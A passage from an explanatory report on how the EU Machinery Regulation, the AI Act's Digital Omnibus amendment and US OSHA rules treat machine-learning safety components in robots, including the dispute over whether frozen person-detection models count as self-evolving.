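China may act sooner. On 2 December 2026 its industry ministry (MIIT) proposed nine mandatory national standards in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) and invited comments until 9 December. The proposals include electrical and mechanical safety requirements for humanoids, according to the state news agency Xinhua. They are plans to write standards, so they don't yet limit how often a robot may fall when it tries to stop.

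## The EU Machinery Regulation: legal limits for machines that learn

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets the safety requirements for machinery that companies sell or first use in the EU. Unlike voluntary standards, it is legally binding. It replaces a 2006 directive and covers robots and the safety components that suppliers make for them, but not cars, which fall under other laws.

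The manufacturer has to assess the risks, design the machine to meet a list of essential requirements, and declare that it meets them. The manufacturer checks this itself for most machines, but some categories also require a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for the task, to take part.

### Which software needs an outside assessor

Annex I of the Regulation lists these categories in two parts. Products in Part A always need a notified body. Two of its six entries concern machine learning:

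- Point 5 covers safety components that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".
- Point 6 covers machinery with embedded systems of the same kind that nobody has sold separately. The notified body assesses only those systems, not the whole machine.

A safety component can consist of software alone. A neural network is a safety component when a supplier sells it to robot builders, and an embedded system when a robot builder develops it for its own product. A builder who buys a safety component that a notified body has already assessed doesn't need a second assessment just for installing it in a robot.

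Part B includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". Manufacturers can assess these devices themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that are specific to that category and cover all the relevant requirements. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the requirements it covers.

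### Whether a frozen model evolves

The Regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. This is a serious gap because developers usually train a detector once and freeze its weights before sale. Such a detector uses machine learning, but its behaviour no longer changes, so it is unclear whether the term covers it.

The testing and certification company Intertek (2025) argues that frozen models count as self-evolving, because the risk comes from how a trained network reaches its results and freezing the weights doesn't remove it. Its example is a network that monitors manufacturing equipment and responds to patterns that weren't in its training data. Intertek would profit from more compulsory assessments, and it cites "expert interpretations" without naming any experts.

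The example is weak, since a laser scanner also responds to objects nobody has tested it with. The wording of point 5 is a bigger problem for Intertek, because if training before sale were enough to make behaviour self-evolving, every machine learning system would qualify and the words "self-evolving behaviour" would add nothing. Elsewhere the Regulation refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to hazards from its intended evolution over its lifecycle, which suggests that "self-evolving" refers to behaviour that changes after sale.

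The recitals, which give the reasons for a law, can support either side. Recital 55 exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen detector can no longer learn, which favours the exemption. But its ability or inability to recognise a crouching worker came from training, not programming, which weighs against the exemption.

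Recital 54 supports Intertek's position. It lists the data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity of these systems as reasons for outside assessment, and a frozen network also depends on its data and is opaque. The explanatory text in a draft of the law published by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) treats software updates after sale and the difficulty of fully assessing machine learning before sale as separate concerns, and the second applies to frozen models.

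Another argument for the broad reading is that the narrow one leaves points 5 and 6 with hardly any products to cover. ISO/IEC TR 5469 allows AI to learn during use only at level D, where it has no effect on a safety function, so a manufacturer who follows that advice will never sell a person detector that learns on site.

The narrow reading has a slight advantage because it fits the wording better. The broad reading fits the reasons stated in the recitals better, but recitals help courts interpret a law and can't extend its list of categories. The Commission could end the dispute by using its power to amend Annex I. Until someone settles it, a manufacturer who wants to avoid selling an improperly assessed robot would be wise to involve a notified body.

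### The missing guidance

The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, but the part on AI isn't ready. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article by a vendor of compliance software, reports that the Commission had released four chapters by 11 November 2026, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The group of editors had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions, ten weeks before the Regulation applies.

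The guide won't be binding. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April, describe it as purely supportive. They also record that the Commission and the standards bodies were reviewing about 670 existing standards, and that the Commission would add restrictions where a standard doesn't cover the new requirements, such as those on AI. ISO/IEC TS 22440 could eventually provide a technical basis for the parts that existing standards don't cover.

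At the same meeting, France objected that the draft revision of ISO 12100 allows alternatives to fixed and interlocking guards where such guards aren't practical, while the Regulation requires physical barriers. The Regulation accepts sensors as protection against moving parts, but where an operator has to reach into the working area during operation, it requires guards around the sections that the work doesn't involve. A strict reading of that rule would cause problems for robot arms that work beside people without a fence. The participants agreed that the draft needs to align better with the law.

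### Hazards that develop after the sale

The risk assessment in the Regulation follows the same steps as ISO 12100, starting with the limits of the machine. The Regulation adds that the manufacturer must include hazards it can foresee, at the time of sale, from the intended evolution of a machine that works with varying levels of autonomy. It also adds interactions between machines that work together as an integral whole. These probably include a fleet of warehouse robots under shared traffic software, so the assessment would need to cover the longer delay with 50 robots in Negri's scenario.

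For machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying autonomy, the Regulation sets three further requirements for the control system:

- It must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- It must allow the recording of data on the decisions of software-based safety systems, and those data must remain available for one year.
- Someone must be able to correct the machine at all times in order to keep it safe.

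A conventional controller can enforce the movement space, but for a robot that follows everyday instructions, the task is as hard to define as the use limits under ISO 12100. The regulation doesn't specify how narrow the definition must be, so a manufacturer might satisfy the wording with a task as broad as "helps in the kitchen". The same tension appears in Recital 12, which describes current machines as working on defined tasks in structured environments but says they are expected to move into unstructured ones.

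The one-year limit could also hamper investigations. Authorities may request the data only to check whether the machine complies with the requirements. A search nearly three years after the Goseong accident found no published outcome. If an authority requested a robot's decision data that late, the manufacturer might already have deleted them.

### Four robots under the Regulation

| Robot | Must a notified body assess the learned software? | Main doubt |
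|---|---|---|
| Person detector, trained once and frozen | Yes on the broad reading. On the narrow one, probably yes if a supplier sells it as a separate device, and no if the robot builder embeds its own | Whether a frozen model is self-evolving |
| Person detector retrained in the field | Yes | What the certificate covers after retraining |
| Learned planner behind a conventional scanner | No | Whether the builder relies on the planner to protect people |
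| Robot that receives a new model by update | Only if the model performs a safety function, and then as for the first two | Whether the manufacturer foresaw the update, and whether the change is substantial |

The dispute matters less for the frozen detector if a supplier sells it as a complete device with a camera. The device would then belong in Part B even on the narrow reading, because it detects people. No harmonised standards on AI were available under the Regulation in August, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European policy on occupational risks. The supplier therefore can't use self-assessment and needs a notified body on either reading.

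Software without a camera is harder to classify. It may not be a "device", and the Regulation's list of safety components has separate entries for safety software and for devices that detect people. Part B includes these devices and "logic units", but has no general entry for safety software.

If a robot builder develops the detector and sells it only inside its own robot, whether the builder needs an outside assessor depends on the reading. Industrial robots as such aren't in Annex I, so on the narrow reading the builder can assess the detector without one. A supplier would then need an outside assessor for the same network, and nothing about the risk to workers justifies the difference.

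The detector retrained in the field clearly evolves. The word "partially" suggests that it does even if only its threshold or last layers adapt. Suppose a robot adjusts its detector every night using that day's images. After a month, the robot has run 30 versions that the notified body never examined, and the Regulation doesn't explain how a certificate could cover them.

It also forbids the machine to change its own settings or rules, including while it learns, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. For this robot, the builder would have to show that nightly training can never make the detector miss people it used to detect. That would be difficult, because training on images from a week in which everyone walks upright could make the detector worse at recognising someone crouching. It would be better to collect images on site, train a copy elsewhere, test it, and release it as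 an update.

The learned planner doesn't need a notified body as long as the scanner provides the protection. The scanner is a Part B device, which its manufacturer will normally have assessed. But a builder might choose a short protective field because the planner is supposed to slow the robot to 0.5 m/s near workstations. If the planner fails to slow it down from 2 m/s, the robot needs sixteen times the braking distance it would need at 0.5 m/s, and the field is too short to protect people.

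Slowing down is then a safety function that learned software performs. The builder can avoid this by sizing the field for the highest speed or by having a conventional controller enforce the lower speed.

### When an update makes a different machine

Changing the software after the sale raises the question of whether the robot is still the machine that the manufacturer assessed. Under the Regulation, a change counts as a "substantial modification" only if it meets all of these conditions:

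1. Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
2. The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties and must carry out a new conformity assessment. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

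The fourth condition produces strange results for software because the classification depends on the remedy. A warehouse operator might install another company's person detector and find that the miss rate rises from one in 1,000 encounters to one in 500. If the operator has to add a laser scanner and connect it to the safety controller, the modification is substantial. If lowering the detector's threshold is enough, the robot needs no new device, so the change may not be substantial, even though the risk has doubled in both cases. Recital 26 uses the looser phrase "new significant protective measures", which could include a change of threshold.

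A manufacturer's own planned updates are never substantial modifications, because they fail the second condition. Under recital 32, however, the original risk assessment should cover the updates that the manufacturer foresees. A manufacturer can't measure the miss rate of a future model, but a careful one could set the tests that every later model has to pass, with separate results for people who crouch or whose legs are hidden. It could also state which changes the plan excludes, such as a new camera or a higher speed. The Regulation doesn't specify how detailed a plan has to be before an update counts as foreseen, so a careless manufacturer could write only that it will update the software regularly.

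The regulation handles an indefinite boundary in time according to what the manufacturer foresaw. That works well for an update with a narrow purpose and fixed tests, but badly for a general-purpose robot whose manufacturer can't yet describe the abilities it expects each new model to bring.

The same update can also have different consequences for old and new robots. A robot that goes on sale with the new model must meet the requirements with that model. A robot already in a warehouse needs a new conformity assessment only if the change is substantial. However, a manufacturer with a certificate for the detector must tell the notified body about changes that could affect compliance. Every robot must keep a log of its safety software versions for five years after each upload, so investigators should at least be able to tell which model was running. The rules on modification don't apply if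 a detector gets worse without an update, as under the new lamps in Negri's warehouse.

### Moving machinery within the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its own requirements for high-risk AI systems, including some that serve as safety components in products. Annex I lists the relevant product laws in two sections. For products covered by a law in Section A, the Act's requirements apply alongside those of that law. For products covered by a law in Section B, most of the Act doesn't apply, and the requirements have to be introduced through the product law.

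The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts using powers delegated by the European Parliament and the Council of member states.

These acts have to reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on training data, accuracy, robustness, human oversight, quality management, logs, monitoring after the sale and the reporting of serious incidents. For robots, the rules on data and monitoring could matter most. The data rules could require manufacturers to look for gaps such as the missing yellow vests in Negri's example, and monitoring could reveal a detector that is slowly getting worse.

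The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028. The Parliament and the Council normally have two months to object, and either can extend this by another two. The Commission therefore has to send them the text by about the beginning of June 2028, or by early April to allow for an extension. If it sends the text that late, manufacturers would have almost no time to prepare after the final decision. Until harmonised standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

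The dispute over frozen models also affects which AI the delegated acts will cover. They will cover only AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, and one condition for that classification is that the product law requires a third-party assessment. If a robot builder can approve its own frozen detector, the detector may also be exempt from the new rules on data and monitoring. It is less clear whether Part B devices meet this condition, because their manufacturers need a notified body only when they can't rely on harmonised standards.

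### One procedure, and protection in the meantime

The main argument for the change is that manufacturers no longer face two overlapping sets of requirements. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should in principle not have to assess a detector under the AI Act and then the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. Assessing the two together should also give better results, because a detector's miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing the robot's speed, its braking distance and the other safeguards.

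The objection is that people who work near robots lose protection in the meantime. The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, but the AI-specific requirements may not apply until August 2028. Manufacturers could then sell robots for more than 18 months without meeting the AI Act's duties on training data, monitoring and incident reports.

Most of that delay would have happened even if machinery had stayed in Section A, because the same law postponed the AI Act's requirements for products to 2 August 2028. The general requirements of the Machinery Regulation apply from the first day, so a manufacturer who knows that its detector misses crouching workers can't use the missing AI rules as an excuse to sell the robot.

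That reply answers the objection about timing, but two weaknesses remain. If the machinery sector had stayed in Section A, the AI Act's requirements would have applied automatically from August 2028. They now depend on the Commission finishing its work, and if it is late, robots may have no AI-specific rules on data or monitoring. EUROGIP also cautions that the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain.

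The other weakness concerns employers' duties. The AI Act requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace and to assign trained people to oversee it. The delegated acts don't have to reflect these duties, and the Machinery Regulation mainly regulates manufacturers. The loss has no end date, but it is only partial because other EU laws already oblige employers to inform workers about dangerous equipment.

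### The American contrast

The United States places the main duty on the employer instead of the manufacturer. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has no standard specific to robots. Employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm, and must also follow general rules on machine guards and locking off power. The American robot standard, R15.06, adopts ISO 10218 and is voluntary, but inspectors can use such a standard as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard.

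An American robot builder doesn't have to decide whether its frozen detector is self-evolving, because no general federal rule requires an outside assessor to examine it before sale. The builder can deploy a new model faster, but the employer has to judge whether the robot is safe, usually with much less information about the training data than the builder. If the detector misses a crouching worker, the employer may also argue that nobody had recognised that hazard. The federal rules protect employees, so they don't help someone whose robot works at home, whereas the Machinery Regulation also covers consumer machines.
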